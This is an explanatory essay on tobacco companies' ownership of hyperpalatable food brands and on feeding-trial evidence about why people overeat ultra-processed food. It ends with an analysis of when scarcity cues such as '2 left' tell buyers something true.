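In *US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system*, Fazzino, Jun and colleagues (2023) used internal industry documents to identify brands owned by tobacco companies. They then used US Department of Agriculture nutrition data to compare 105 foods from those brands with 587 other foods from 1988 to 2001. The tobacco-owned foods were 29% more likely to meet the definition of hyperpalatable based on fat and sodium, and 80% more likely to meet the one based on carbohydrates and sodium. By 2018, the difference between brands that tobacco companies had once owned and other brands had disappeared. More than 57% of foods met the fat-and-sodium definition, and more than 17% met the carbohydrate-and-sodium definition.

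The comparison doesn't show why the foods differed. Philip Morris owned Oscar Mayer, which made bologna, and Kraft, which made processed cheese. A company that buys such businesses acquires a lot of salty, fatty food before changing any recipes. Tobacco owners may also have pushed their food brands harder to make whatever sold, or applied what they knew about addiction. Any of these three explanations would produce such a gap. When asked about the companies' intent, Fazzino said in KU Life Span Institute's *Study Shows Food from Tobacco-owned brands more 'hyperpalatable' than competitors' food* that "we can't really say from this data".

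*The battle over "food addiction"* cites the study by Fazzino and colleagues as demonstrating that tobacco companies bought food companies to raise the sugar content of certain products and increase consumption, but both differences they report are in foods high in sodium.

### "That's what the consumer wants"

The industry answers that it sells people what they like. At a private meeting in 1999, a Kraft vice president proposed to the heads of America's largest food companies that they cut back on salt, sugar and fat. According to people who were there, Stephen Sanger of General Mills replied that his company already offered products for worried shoppers, but that people mostly bought what tasted good, and he would not change recipes that worked. Geoffrey Bible, a former head of Philip Morris, defended Lunchables in a similar way, telling the journalist Michael Moss that "we're not putting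 a gun to their head to eat it". If the company gave people less sugar and salt, he said, they would buy less and a competitor would take the market.

Food companies can't make people buy whatever the companies want to sell. Moskowitz notes that the failure rates usually quoted for new foods are above 50%. The Lunchables team tried a low-fat version, but it tasted worse and sold poorly, and the company soon dropped it. Many customers also know that a tray with a chocolate bar in it isn't healthy, and they are entitled to want it anyway.

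But Bible was partly admitting that companies could not afford to stop even if they thought they should. He called the position "sort of trapped". He was probably right about large changes, but small ones are easier than he made them sound. Because liking changes little near its peak, a company can often remove some sugar or salt without losing customers, as Cadbury did to save money. Kraft told Moss in 2011 that it had cut salt, sugar and fat across the Lunchables line by about 10%, in steps small enough that customers would be less likely to notice. Companies can also use the search method to make such changes. Moskowitz describes a project that tested 29 versions of an ingredient mixture to lower the sodium in a company's main product while keeping it acceptable to customers. A company that wants a healthier recipe can add that requirement to the search, but the requirement won't come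 from ratings or sales.

### Overeating that nobody planned

Suppose a company sells two kinds of cheese puff that cost the same and got the same ratings from tasters. A household finishes a bag of the first in a week and a bag of the second in four days. If it replaces each bag when it runs out, it buys 52 bags of the first in a year, or 91 of the second. The company drops the slower seller, develops five variations on the other, and again keeps the one that sells best. After several rounds it has a puff that people find hard to stop eating, though its managers have looked only at sales and may believe they have found the puff people like best.

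Whether the household is now overeating depends on what else it eats. If the extra puffs replace other calories, it may be no worse off than before. The sales figures are the same whether or not they do, so the process doesn't favour harmless extra eating over harmful extra eating. A puff so filling that people were content with half a bag would be at a disadvantage, unless customers valued that enough to pay more for it.

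Other commercial pressures can work in the same direction for reasons unrelated to appetite. The nutrition researcher Kevin Hall explains in IFT's *Probing the Gray Areas of UPF Research* that manufacturers take water out of many foods to prevent bacterial growth and make them keep longer. This also concentrates the calories. Drane tried putting fresh carrots in Lunchables and gave up because they would not survive the weeks or months of transport and storage. Neither decision required anyone to want customers to eat more. (Whether hyperpalatable or calorie-dense foods do raise intake is a question for feeding trials.)

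The companies may still be at fault. In December 2025 the San Francisco City Attorney sued several of them. *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* (Ludwig, 2026) reports the suit's allegation that they colluded "with the intent of hacking human biological instincts" to increase consumption. A court may find that some of them did, and proof of intent would matter a great deal for blame and damages. But well-meaning executives who chose recipes by sales would still pick the puff whose bag is finished in four days over the one whose bag lasts a week.

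## Do hyperpalatable foods make people overeat, and why?

A company that keeps whichever snack people finish fastest may end up selling food that makes them overeat. Researchers test whether real products do this by serving people meals, letting them eat as much as they like and weighing what is left. These experiments show that people often eat more hyperpalatable food. But they offer surprisingly little evidence that people like it more, so they lend little support to the popular explanation that it is too delicious to resist.

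### What counts as hyperpalatable

Researchers long used the word "hyperpalatable" loosely, for things like fast food and desserts. Fazzino, Rohde and Sullivan (2019), in *Hyper-Palatable Foods*, replaced these descriptions with numbers. A solid food is hyperpalatable if it passes any one of three tests:

- **Fat with sodium:** more than 25% of its calories come from fat, and sodium makes up at least 0.30% of its weight.
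- **Fat with sugar:** more than 20% of its calories come from fat and more than 20% from sugar.
- **Carbohydrate with sodium:** more than 40% of its calories come from carbohydrate, not counting sugar and fibre, and sodium makes up at least 0.20% of its weight.

Suppose 100 grams of cheese puffs contain 560 calories, 35 grams of fat, 54 grams of carbohydrate (including 3 of sugar and 1 of fibre) and 0.9 grams of sodium. A gram of fat supplies 9 calories, so fat accounts for 315 of the 560 calories, or 56%. Sodium is 0.9% of the weight, so the puffs easily pass the first test. They fail the other two because sugar, at 4 calories per gram, supplies only 2% of the calories, and the 50 grams of carbohydrate other than sugar and fibre supply 36%.

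Fazzino and colleagues collected 75 foods that earlier publications had called hyperpalatable, looked up their nutrients, and set the thresholds so that 70 of them qualified. The other five were sweet foods such as jam and gummy bears. The thresholds aren't based on measurements of how much people like or eat these foods.

Of the 7,757 foods in a US government database, 62% qualified as hyperpalatable under these tests, including 85% of the egg dishes. Two boiled eggs would qualify with half a gram of added salt. No raw fruit, meat or fish qualified, but chives and rocket did, because they have so few calories that traces of fat and sugar make up more than a fifth of the total.

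This definition is too broad to pick out the foods that companies have worked hardest to make appealing, since it puts a cheese puff in the same class as a salted omelette. The American database isn't unusual. In *The prevalence and co-occurrence of emulsifiers, thickeners and stabilizers in food products*, 58% of 41,899 products in Norway met the definition. In *Nutrients or processing?*, 47% of 2,665 items in Britain did, about four-fifths of them ultra-processed. Measuring how far a food exceeds the thresholds might be more useful. Jun, Knowles and Fazzino (2025), in *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data*, found that qualifying foods in 17 countries exceeded them by 70% to 229%.

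Ludwig, an obesity researcher at Harvard, calls the idea circular. He argues that scientists define hyperpalatable foods by nutrient combinations linked to overeating, then explain the overeating by saying that the foods are too palatable. This is a fair complaint about the name, because nobody checked that people find these foods especially palatable. But the thresholds refer only to fat, sugar, starch and salt, so researchers can test whether people eat more of the foods that meet them, and could find that they don't.

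### Hall's inpatient trial

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known feeding trial, which compared ultra-processed with unprocessed food. Ten men and ten women lived in a research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days and spent two weeks on each diet, in random order. Their three daily meals and snacks provided about twice as many calories as they needed, and they could eat as much or as little as they wanted. They knew the researchers were comparing processed with unprocessed food, but they wore loose clothing and didn't see their daily weights.

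The researchers matched the meals on offer for calories, sugar, fat, sodium and fibre. The ultra-processed diet contained little fibre of its own, so they had to dissolve extra fibre in its drinks.

People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kilograms during the two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms during the two weeks on the unprocessed diet. Part of the difference in weight was probably water, since they also ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet, but body fat also rose by 0.4 kilograms on that diet and fell by 0.3 kilograms on the unprocessed one. Almost all the extra calories came from fat and carbohydrate, and people ate them at meals, especially lunch, rather than between meals.

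Because the hospital supplied all the food, price, convenience and advertising can't explain the result. But the result is less clear-cut because the gap between the diets narrowed during the trial. People's intake fell by about 25 calories with each day on the ultra-processed diet, compared with about 8 on the unprocessed diet. The gap was still 459 calories in the second week, but if it had kept shrinking at that pace, it would have closed about three weeks later. There is no particular reason to expect it to shrink at a constant rate, and a two-week trial can't show whether it would have closed.

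Second, each person spent one day a week in a sealed room that measured their energy use. Those days had their own menus, and people ate almost the same amount on both diets, 2,651 calories on the ultra-processed one and 2,627 on the other. The effect therefore seems to have depended on the specific dishes served, or possibly on the room, and not simply on whether the food was ultra-processed.

### Eating more without liking it more

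Hall and colleagues also asked people to rate how pleasant the meals were on a 100-point scale. The average ratings for the two diets differed by 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. Hunger and fullness didn't differ significantly either, once the researchers adjusted for how much people had eaten. So people ate about a fifth more calories on one diet even though they seemed to like both about equally.

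This is the most important finding for anyone who wants to use eating as a measure of liking, but the evidence for it is limited. People rated meals on only four days, around the time they changed diets, and gave each rating after the first bite. With 20 people, the true gap could plausibly have been as large as 11 points. The ratings make a big difference in first impressions unlikely, but they don't measure how much people enjoyed the food later in the meal.

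Later bites matter because a food's appeal fades as people eat it, an effect called sensory-specific satiety. Fazzino and colleagues suggest that the appeal of hyperpalatable foods may fade more slowly, and cite an experiment in which this happened with white bread compared with wholewheat. If so, people could rate two dishes the same at the first bite but want to keep eating one of them for longer. To test this, researchers would need to collect ratings throughout the meal.

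Even so, people may eat more of a food without liking it more, and Hall's trial gives good reason to think they often do. This matters for welfare. If a woman eats 500 extra calories a day because she loves the food, one can argue that she is accepting some weight gain in return for pleasure. That argument is much weaker if she likes the food no better than what she ate the week before. She does get more mouthfuls of something pleasant, but she probably would not have chosen to gain weight for them.

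### Do other trials agree?

A trial in Japan found an even larger effect. Nine men with overweight or obesity ate an ultra-processed diet for one week and a less processed diet for another, with two weeks between. On the ultra-processed diet, they ate 813 more calories a day and gained 1.1 kilograms more. The researchers attributed the difference to less chewing, according to *Ultra-processed foods and calories* (Nestle, 2024). But *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* points out that the diets also differed in the amount and type of fibre, the men knew which diet they were on, and the sample was very small. The trial supports Hall's finding that people ate more on an ultra-processed diet, but 813 calories a day is not a reliable estimate of how much more.

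*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) tested whether a diet high in ultra-processed food changes how much people eat afterwards. Twenty-seven people aged 18 to 25 spent two weeks on a diet with 81% of its calories from ultra-processed food, and two weeks on a diet with none. Both diets supplied just enough calories to keep their weight steady. After each diet, they could eat freely from a buffet. Overall, they ate the same amount after either diet. Those aged 18 to 21 ate more after the ultra-processed diet, but this result comes from an exploratory comparison of age groups, so it needs repeating.

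This result doesn't contradict Hall's. The two diets had the same energy density, and the researchers fixed the portions, so the young people couldn't overeat during the two weeks. If ultra-processed food makes people overeat mainly through the properties of the meal in front of them, there is no reason to expect the earlier diet to affect how much they eat at a later buffet where everyone is offered the same food.

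*A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* describes another trial, which gave 43 young men a more processed diet and a less processed one at home for three weeks each. Their calorie intake didn't differ between the diets, but they lost weight on the less processed one. The trial is a weak test of appetite because the researchers assigned the men an adequate or an excessive supply of calories and had no objective check on what they ate.

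In the longest trial, 55 British adults with overweight or obesity ate a diet of ready-made, ultra-processed food and a diet of minimally processed food for eight weeks each. Both diets met national guidelines for healthy eating. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* reports that participants lost about 1% of their weight on the ultra-processed diet and 2% on the minimally processed one. So an ultra-processed diet doesn't have to cause weight gain. Hall, who also worked on this trial, told Liebman in an interview for the magazine *Nutrition Action* that the minimally processed diet had fewer calories per gram.

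### Energy density

If people tend to eat about the same weight of food whatever it contains, they will get more calories from energy-dense meals without noticing. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* reports that people did eat about the same weight in many experiments where researchers secretly changed a meal's energy density.

The two diets in Hall's first trial matched in energy density only if drinks are counted. The solid food on the ultra-processed diet had about 85% more calories per gram. Since drinks do little to fill people up, this difference in the solid food was probably a large part of why people ate more on the ultra-processed diet.

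People partly adjusted for the higher calorie density of ultra-processed food by eating less of it. Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2026), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, reanalyzed Hall's trial and found that the average meal weighed 666 grams and contained 719 calories on the unprocessed diet, compared with 424 grams and 830 calories on the ultra-processed one. At the ultra-processed meals' density of 1.96 calories per gram, 719 calories would have weighed 367 grams. People would therefore have had to eat 299 grams less per meal to keep their calories level. They ate 242 grams less, about four-fifths of the necessary cut, which was not enough to prevent weight gain.

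A re-analysis of 1,635 of these meals had linked intake to both energy density and the share of hyperpalatable food. To separate the two, Hall ran a second inpatient trial (registered as NCT05290064), in which people spent a week on each of four diets. The slides for his talk about it, Hall (2024), in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, show what the meals contained:

| Diet | Calories from ultra-processed food | Calories from hyperpalatable food | Calories per gram, without drinks |
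|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 |
| Ultra-processed, low in both | 81% | 55% | 1.01 |
| Ultra-processed, energy-dense only | 80% | 56% | 1.90 |
| Ultra-processed, high in both | 88% | 74% | 1.95 |

In 2025, Hall told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*This scientist studies ultra-processed foods. Here's what he eats in a day*) that his team was still analysing the data. The only available figures are interim and cover the first 18 of a planned 36 people, so the final results may differ.

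In the interim analysis, people ate about 1,000 calories a day more on the diet high in both energy density and hyperpalatable food than on the minimally processed diet. The slides also give differences of about 170, 630 and 200 calories, which add up to 1,000 and so are probably the steps from each row of the table to the next. If so, switching to ultra-processed food without changing either property added 170 calories, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly doubling the energy density added 630. Raising the share of hyperpalatable food added 200, which could also be due to chance, though less easily.

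Nestle, a nutrition scholar to whom Hall sent the slides, takes the 630 calories to be the difference between the second diet in the table and the last. Energy density would then account for 430 calories and ultra-processing itself for 370. But Hall told Liebman that people did not overeat on the ultra-processed diet that was low in both, which fits 170 calories much better than 370. On either reading, energy density had a larger effect than the share of hyperpalatable food.

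This comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the trial nearly doubled energy density but raised the share of calories from hyperpalatable food only from 56% on the minimally processed diet to 74%. A share as high as 56% is hard to avoid when the definition covers most dishes. A diet with much less hyperpalatable food might have reduced intake further, but these figures can't show whether it would.

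Energy density, too, is a partial explanation. *Discordance between gut-derived appetite hormones and energy intake in humans* discusses another inpatient study, in which a low-carbohydrate diet had about twice the energy density of a low-fat one. People ate more calories at the low-carbohydrate meals, but energy density accounted for only about a quarter of the difference.

### Eating rate

Soft food is quick to eat, and a person who eats quickly can take in a lot before feeling full. In Hall's first trial, people ate the ultra-processed meals faster by 7.4 grams and 17 calories a minute. The second figure depends on energy density as well as speed:

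calories per minute = calories per gram × grams per minute

A person who eats 40 grams a minute of food with one calorie per gram takes in 400 calories in ten minutes. If the food has two calories per gram and is soft enough to eat at 50 grams a minute, the total is 1,000. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* found that ultra-processed foods supply more calories per minute on average, though both processed and unprocessed foods varied widely.

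The clearest evidence that eating rate matters comes from trials that change the texture of food without switching to unprocessed food. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, 41 people spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet with textures that made them eat quickly and two weeks on one with textures that slowed them down. Eating rate differed by an average of 43% between the two diets. People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slower diet, and 37 of the 41 cut their intake by at least 80 calories. The effect didn't fade during the two weeks. An 11-day trial, *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, also found that people who ate less because of slower textures didn't make up for it later.

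Texture can change how much people eat without changing how much they like the food. In *Consistent effect of eating rate on food and energy intake*, Heuven, van Bruinessen and colleagues (2024) served 24 different breakfasts and lunches, half designed for fast eating and half for slow. People ate less of the slow meals, although they liked both kinds about equally.

Still, people can overeat without eating faster. In the interim results of Hall's second trial, eating rate did not differ significantly between the diets, even though intake differed by 1,000 calories. In the comparison of low-carbohydrate and low-fat diets, people ate their low-fat lunches and dinners faster but took in fewer calories. Softness and energy density each seem able to raise intake on their own, and foods such as cheese puffs have both.

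### Fat with carbohydrate

The strongest evidence that nutrient combinations have a special appeal is a 2018 brain-imaging experiment by DiFeliceantonio and colleagues. Participants bid on snacks that contained mostly fat, mostly carbohydrate, or both. They offered more for the snacks with both, even though all three kinds had similar calories and participants had rated them as equally familiar and liked. The combination also produced a stronger response in brain areas involved in reward than either nutrient did alone. Apparently people can want a food enough to pay extra for it without saying that they like it more.

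Brunstrom and colleagues report that researchers in Britain and the United States have replicated the preference for mixed foods. To study it in whole meals, they used a blend index:

blend index = 1 − |2*x* − 1|

Here *x* is carbohydrate's share of the combined calories from carbohydrate and fat. Pure fat and pure carbohydrate both score 0, an even split of these calories scores 1, and a food that gets a quarter of them from carbohydrate scores 0.5. A croissant scores high, while cheese and pretzels score low.

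In Hall's first trial, people on both diets combined fatty foods with starchy ones, and they ate more calories at meals where the blend was more even. On an index of how even the blend was, the ultra-processed lunches and dinners scored about 0.82 as eaten, compared with 0.74 and 0.72 for the unprocessed ones. An even blend is easier to reach with a ready meal because its ingredients often come already mixed. Together, the blend index and the weight of low-density food in a meal predicted its calories well (a correlation of 0.78). However, this was a later analysis of a trial designed for something else, and low-density food, such as vegetables, is itself part of the meal whose calories were being predicted.

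The mixture of fat and carbohydrate can't explain the difference at breakfast. Ultra-processed and unprocessed breakfasts had almost the same mixture, yet people ate 144 more calories at the ultra-processed ones.

Salt may add to the effect. Fazzino and colleagues cite small experiments in which combining fat with salt increased how much people ate by up to 30%. Ludwig asks why home-cooked food with the same combinations wouldn't have the same effect, and perhaps it would. The thresholds apply to buttered, salted potatoes wherever someone cooks them, and half of Hall's minimally processed diet was hyperpalatable, so these combinations are not an industrial invention. But industry can also put them into food that is dry, soft and ready to eat.

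### Protein and blood sugar

In Hall's first trial, people ate the same amount of protein on both diets, to within 2 calories a day. Protein leverage, the hypothesis that people keep eating until they have had enough protein, would explain this. Protein made up 15.6% of the calories on offer in the unprocessed diet and 14% in the ultra-processed one, so people had to eat about 11% more calories on the ultra-processed diet to get the same amount of protein. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most half of the extra 508 calories. They also wonder why people who were short of protein didn't just eat more of the high-protein dishes.

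Protein can explain less of the overeating in the second trial. It supplied 19% of the calories in the minimally processed meals and 18% in the ultra-processed meals that were high in both properties. If people ate enough of the ultra-processed meals to get the same amount of protein, they would eat only about 6% more calories, far less than the 1,000 extra calories in the interim results.

Ludwig prefers a metabolic explanation, in which processing makes starch and sugar faster to digest, so blood sugar and insulin rise quickly, then blood sugar drops and people get hungry again. He cites an experiment with two meals matched for calories, nutrients and sweetness. Four hours after the faster-digesting meal, people had lower blood sugar, felt hungrier and showed more activity in a brain region linked to craving. *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger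 insulin surge* (Dolan, 2026) reports a newer trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a whole-food meal with nearly identical nutrients.

These findings show that meals with the same nutrients can affect the body differently, but they fit less well with what people ate in Hall's trials. According to his slides, the diets in the first trial had the same glycemic load, a measure of how much a diet's carbohydrate raises blood sugar. People also ate the extra food at meals and didn't snack more between them, though one might expect more snacking if a drop in blood sugar had made them hungry. Blood sugar may matter more over months or years, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason people overate in these two weeks.

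### Is the food too tasty?

Valicente and colleagues make the most thorough sceptical case. They argue that palatability depends more on recipes, culture, age and familiarity than on processing, and that it accounts for less than 5% of the variation in how many calories people eat. They take the similar ratings in Hall's first trial as confirmation that palatability did not affect the results. They also think it unwise to advise people against ultra-processed food before anyone has shown that it causes weight gain and how.

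Peter Rogers, a psychologist at Bristol, and his colleagues reported a compatible finding in *Appetite* that a food's level of processing did not predict how much people liked it. According to Brunstrom and colleagues, Rogers and his colleagues have also argued that people favour foods that mix fat and carbohydrate evenly because these provide a lot of energy for how full they make people feel. If so, a food's appeal depends on its recipe rather than on whether it is classed as ultra-processed under Nova.

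The sceptics are right that nobody has shown ultra-processed food to be unusually delicious, but the figure of 5% is weaker evidence than it looks. Valicente and colleagues themselves explain it by noting that nearly all the food people now eat is highly palatable. When every dish is good, differences in taste can't explain much of the variation in eating, just as differences in height explain little of the scoring in a league of very tall basketball players. People might still eat less if the food were bland. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* cites studies in which people ate more when the food was more palatable.

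Their review also dates from 2023, when Hall's was the only trial of its kind. Trials have since shown that the texture of food can change how much people eat for two weeks, and interim results from Hall's second trial suggest that energy density can too. Unprocessed food can also be soft, and some of it, such as nuts, is very energy-dense, so the sceptics can reasonably argue that processing is the wrong thing to blame. But people who eat soft, energy-dense food every day still get the extra calories, however that food is classified.

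A better test of taste would serve people plain and tastier versions of the same dishes for several weeks, matched for texture and energy density, and ask them to rate the food throughout the meal. Without such a trial, the most plausible account is that people choose food largely because they like it, and that energy density and texture then strongly influence how many calories they eat.

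## When does scarcity tell a buyer something true?

Liking sweet food was once a fair guide to what was worth eating, mostly because of which foods were available. Low stock can be a fair guide to what is worth buying, depending on why it is low. Suppose a greengrocer puts out two crates of peaches in the morning, and by noon one is nearly empty and the other nearly full. A customer arriving then knows nothing about either crate, but earlier customers may have smelled the peaches, squeezed them or eaten some the day before. She would do well to buy from the emptier crate, though earlier customers have probably taken its best peaches.

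Debo and van Ryzin (2009) argue in *Creating Sales with Stock-outs* that other people's purchases matter most for products such as new video games, where reviews give only a general sense of quality. They consider these purchases in many ways the truest sign of whether a product is good.

### What "2 left" is worth

A *scarcity cue* is a message that supply or time is running out, whether true or invented. To see how much a true one can be worth, suppose a shop orders ten pairs of every new shoe, and half of new shoes are well made. Some shoppers can tell which. After a week, 60% of the well-made shoes are down to their last two pairs, but only 20% of the badly made ones are. A buyer who can't judge shoes sees that a pair she is considering has "2 left". Out of every 100 new shoes, 30 are well made and nearly gone, and 10 are badly made and nearly gone. The chance that hers is well made is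 therefore 30/40, or 75%, up from 50%. In the form of Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × (chance of low stock if well made / chance of low stock if badly made)

which here is 1 × 60/20, or 3 to 1.

If the shop prints "2 left" beside every shoe, the message is equally likely for good and bad shoes, so the ratio is 1 and the buyer's chance of getting a well-made shoe stays at 50%. If she still reasons as before, she will believe it is 75%. If half of all shops are honest and the other half always print the message, it appears beside 80% of well-made shoes and 60% of badly made ones, so the chance is about 57%. The chance falls below 50% if shops are honest about their good shoes, which sell anyway, but always print the message beside the bad ones. It is then 60/160, or about 38%, so seeing the message is a reason to buy something else.

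Something similar seems to have happened on eBay with charity claims. *Does Cheap Talk Affect Market Outcomes?* compared sellers who made charity claims that buyers couldn't verify with sellers who made verifiable donations. The first group had lower quality ratings and their listings were less likely to sell, so many buyers had apparently learned to avoid them. In Allon and Bassamboo's model in *Buying from the Babbling Retailer?* (2011), customers take the retailer's motives into account, and a single retailer can't make its own stock information credible.

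Even real purchases can be weak evidence if the buyers were copying one another. Suppose each shopper has a private hunch about a shoe that is right two times in three. The first two like it and buy. The third has a bad feeling about it but reasons that two hunches outweigh one, so she buys too, and so does everyone after her. When all eight pairs are gone, the empty shelf reflects only two people's opinions. If the shoe is badly made, there is a one in nine chance that the first two shoppers both get it wrong. Economists call this herding, and it can happen even when each shopper behaves sensibly and no one lies about the stock.

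### Demand, supply and deadlines

In *Need for uniqueness moderates the effectiveness of different types of scarcity appeals*, participants imagined a shop with only one pair of fancy shoes left in their size. Some learned that the shoes were popular and had sold very well, and others learned that they were a limited edition. In a pilot test, people rated the shoes as about equally scarce under either explanation. But only the popularity explanation gives a buyer evidence that other people looked at the shoes and wanted them.

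*Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) sets out the usual explanations for why each kind of scarcity attracts buyers. When heavy demand has emptied a shelf, people infer that the product is popular and good, or want what others in their group have. When a maker limits supply, people want the product because owning something rare sets them apart. That appeal fades as more people get one, which economists call the snob effect. According to an often-repeated story, Ferrari was founded on the principle of building one car fewer than it could sell.

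A deadline is different again because the offer runs out, even if the product doesn't. Anyone who buys in time gets one, however many others do. Deadlines work through anticipated regret, meaning that people buy now because they expect to regret missing the offer. A true deadline is useful to someone who already wants the product because she knows how long she can wait, but it isn't evidence that the product is good.

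Limited supply can be evidence of quality when the limit is real. A company that deliberately makes too few of something gives up sales, whereas printing "2 left" costs nothing. Stock's *The effects of product scarcity on quality image* presents a model in which a company can sometimes profit by restricting supply to show uninformed buyers that a product is good. This works best when a moderate number of buyers are already informed. Stock and Balachander (2005) argue in *The Making Of A "Hot Product"* that such a model explains why companies use scarcity to sell speciality goods but not staples. Outsiders can't easily tell this strategy from an ordinary shortage. Debo and van Ryzin mention that in 2005 a Microsoft executive had to answer critics who thought the company had held back the Xbox 360 to create holiday hype.

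In 1968, the psychologist Timothy Brock proposed a more general account, called commodity theory, which holds that people value a commodity more when it is harder to get. A commodity is anything useful that one person can possess and pass to another, so the theory covers concert tickets as well as shoes. It predicts that all three kinds of scarcity will raise a product's value, but it doesn't explain how. The effect also doesn't seem to extend to everything people look for. *The effect of target scarcity on visual foraging* tested whether people searching a display would favour the rarer target, and found no strong evidence that they did.

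### The cookie jar

The best-known test of commodity theory used chocolate chip cookies. Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975), in *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*, told female students in North Carolina that they were studying consumer preferences. Each student sat at a table with a glass jar that held either two cookies or ten. A second experimenter then came in. For some students he just checked the supply. For others he swapped the jar for his own, explaining either that he had taken the wrong jar by accident or that his participants had eaten more (or fewer) cookies than expected. The student then tasted a cookie and rated how much she would like to eat more. Averaged over 134 students, the ratings were:

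| What happened to the jar | Wish to eat more (1 = very much, 9 = not at all) |
|---|---|
| Ten cookies throughout | 5.6 |
| Two cookies throughout | 4.2 |
| Ten became two, by accident | 3.5 |
| Ten became two, because others ate more than expected | 2.6 |
| Two became ten, by accident | 6.5 |
| Two became ten, because others ate fewer than expected | 7.0 |

The students wanted the cookies most when other people's appetite had caused the shortage, which fits the idea that they were learning from others. The experimenter also told some students that many more participants would follow and others that only a few would, and this made no difference to how much they wanted the cookies. That fits the same idea, because future participants hadn't tasted the cookies yet and so couldn't provide evidence about them.

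But learning from others can't easily explain the whole effect. Ratings improved by three points from the first row of the table to the fourth, and two of those points appeared when the shortage was accidental. Some students may have guessed that others had emptied the jar, despite what the experimenter told them. Worchel and colleagues suggest instead that people want a thing more when they feel they are losing the freedom to have it, a response psychologists call reactance.

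The students didn't rate scarce cookies as significantly tastier, but their estimates of a fair price did differ significantly. Among those who expected many more participants, the average estimate was about 72 cents a pound when demand had caused the shortage and 46 cents when there were ten cookies throughout. As in Hall's feeding trial, people's wish for more of a food changed without a measurable change in how pleasant they found it.

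Each average in the table comes from only 21 to 24 students. To check whether students had guessed the purpose and played along, the researchers reran four of the conditions in a follow-up with 66 women and questioned them afterwards. The 53 who had not worked out the hypothesis showed the original pattern, though some of the differences could have been due to chance. The 13 who had worked it out showed the opposite pattern, but they were too few for that to mean much. When the researchers included everyone, the scarcity effect disappeared. There may be good reasons to leave out people who saw through an experiment, but a result that depends on leaving them out is fragile.

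No one seems to have published a preregistered direct replication of the cookie result, one whose plan the researchers fix in advance. Collins, in *Replicating scarcity*, describes a project that repeated 20 studies from the wider psychology of scarcity. Only four of the repeats gave significant results, and two of the failures involved scarce products. According to *Scarcity Polarizes Preferences*, a page in FORRT's atlas of replications, people chose 2.92 different vegetables on average when these were scarce and 2.86 when they were abundant. FORRT's *The Dark Side of Scarcity Promotions* reports that limited-quantity promotions didn't make people more aggressive. Neither study tested whether scarcity makes people want a product, so the cookie result remains largely untested.

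### How large is the effect?

Barton and colleagues pooled 416 effects from 131 studies and found that a scarcity cue raised people's intention to buy by 0.31 standard deviations on average. If intentions follow a bell curve, a random person who saw a scarcity cue would be more inclined to buy than a random person who didn't about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

Michael Lynn's older meta-analysis (1991) found a correlation of 0.12 between scarcity and perceived value, equivalent to a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations. *A meta-analysis on the effects of product scarcity* (Ladeira, Lim and colleagues, 2023) put the effect on purchase decisions at 0.28, based on 335 effects from 37 articles. The three estimates are close, but they aren't independent because later reviews draw on much of the same research.

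The studies also mostly measure people's intention to buy rather than their purchases. Of the 193 effects on purchase intention that Barton and colleagues used, 178 came from hypothetical choices and 152 from students. Across the whole collection, only 24 effects concerned actual behaviour and only six came from field studies. The 15 effects on intention from non-hypothetical studies averaged 0.35, which is mildly encouraging, but the true figure could plausibly be from 0.10 to 0.61. Dissertations gave about the same average as published articles, so journals' preference for positive results probably doesn't account for the whole effect.

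Some details support the idea that buyers treat scarcity as evidence. Scarcity cues raised perceived popularity by 0.71 and perceived quality by 0.47, more than they raised the intention to buy. They also had about twice as much effect for unfamiliar brands (0.41) as for familiar ones (0.21), as expected if people rely on the cue when they know little else. Uniqueness seems to matter too, but only for some products. For useful things such as washing powder, heavy demand had a clear effect (0.41) and limited supply had none (−0.02). For products bought for pleasure, limited supply worked better than heavy demand (0.55 against 0.17).

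The reviews disagree about which kind of scarcity works best overall. Barton and colleagues found effects of 0.39 for limited supply, 0.34 for deadlines and 0.28 for demand, differences small enough to be due to chance. Ladeira and colleagues found 0.55 for demand and only 0.19 for limited supply. Their review combined purchase intentions with measures such as desirability and perceived value, which may explain part of the disagreement. The categories are also hard to separate. Ladeira and colleagues give "while stocks last" as an example of scarcity caused by demand, but a shopper could just as easily think the shop ordered too few. Neither ranking is a reliable guide for marketers. The deadline studies that Barton and colleagues collected also all paired the deadline with a sales promotion, so they don't show the effect of a deadline alone.

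### Filling carts on Amazon

The most direct evidence from real shoppers comes from Amazon's Lightning Deals, which offer a fixed number of units at a discount for a few hours. A bar shows the percentage of stock that customers have claimed, and it rises whenever someone puts the product in a cart. Popular products have fuller bars and also keep selling well, so sales alone can't show whether the bar attracts buyers. Cui, Zhang and Bassamboo (2022) solved this problem in *Learning from Inventory Availability Information* by changing the displayed percentage themselves.

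The researchers opened ten Amazon accounts and added 181 randomly chosen deals to all ten carts, and left another 264 deals alone for comparison. Amazon empties a cart after 15 minutes if the customer doesn't pay, so research assistants kept refilling the carts for about an hour. This raised the percentage claimed, as shown on each deal's bar, by an average of 16.5 points. Over the hour, other shoppers claimed an extra 3.4% of the stock, or about 2.1% for every ten points on the bar. For a deal with 35 units, 3.4% is roughly one extra unit in a shopper's cart.

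The bars on these deals stood at only about 26% after the researchers filled their carts, so shoppers had little reason to fear the product would run out. Cui and colleagues therefore attribute the response mainly to learning from other buyers. But shoppers had nothing to learn from these ten "customers", because they belonged to researchers who had picked the deals at random and never meant to buy anything.

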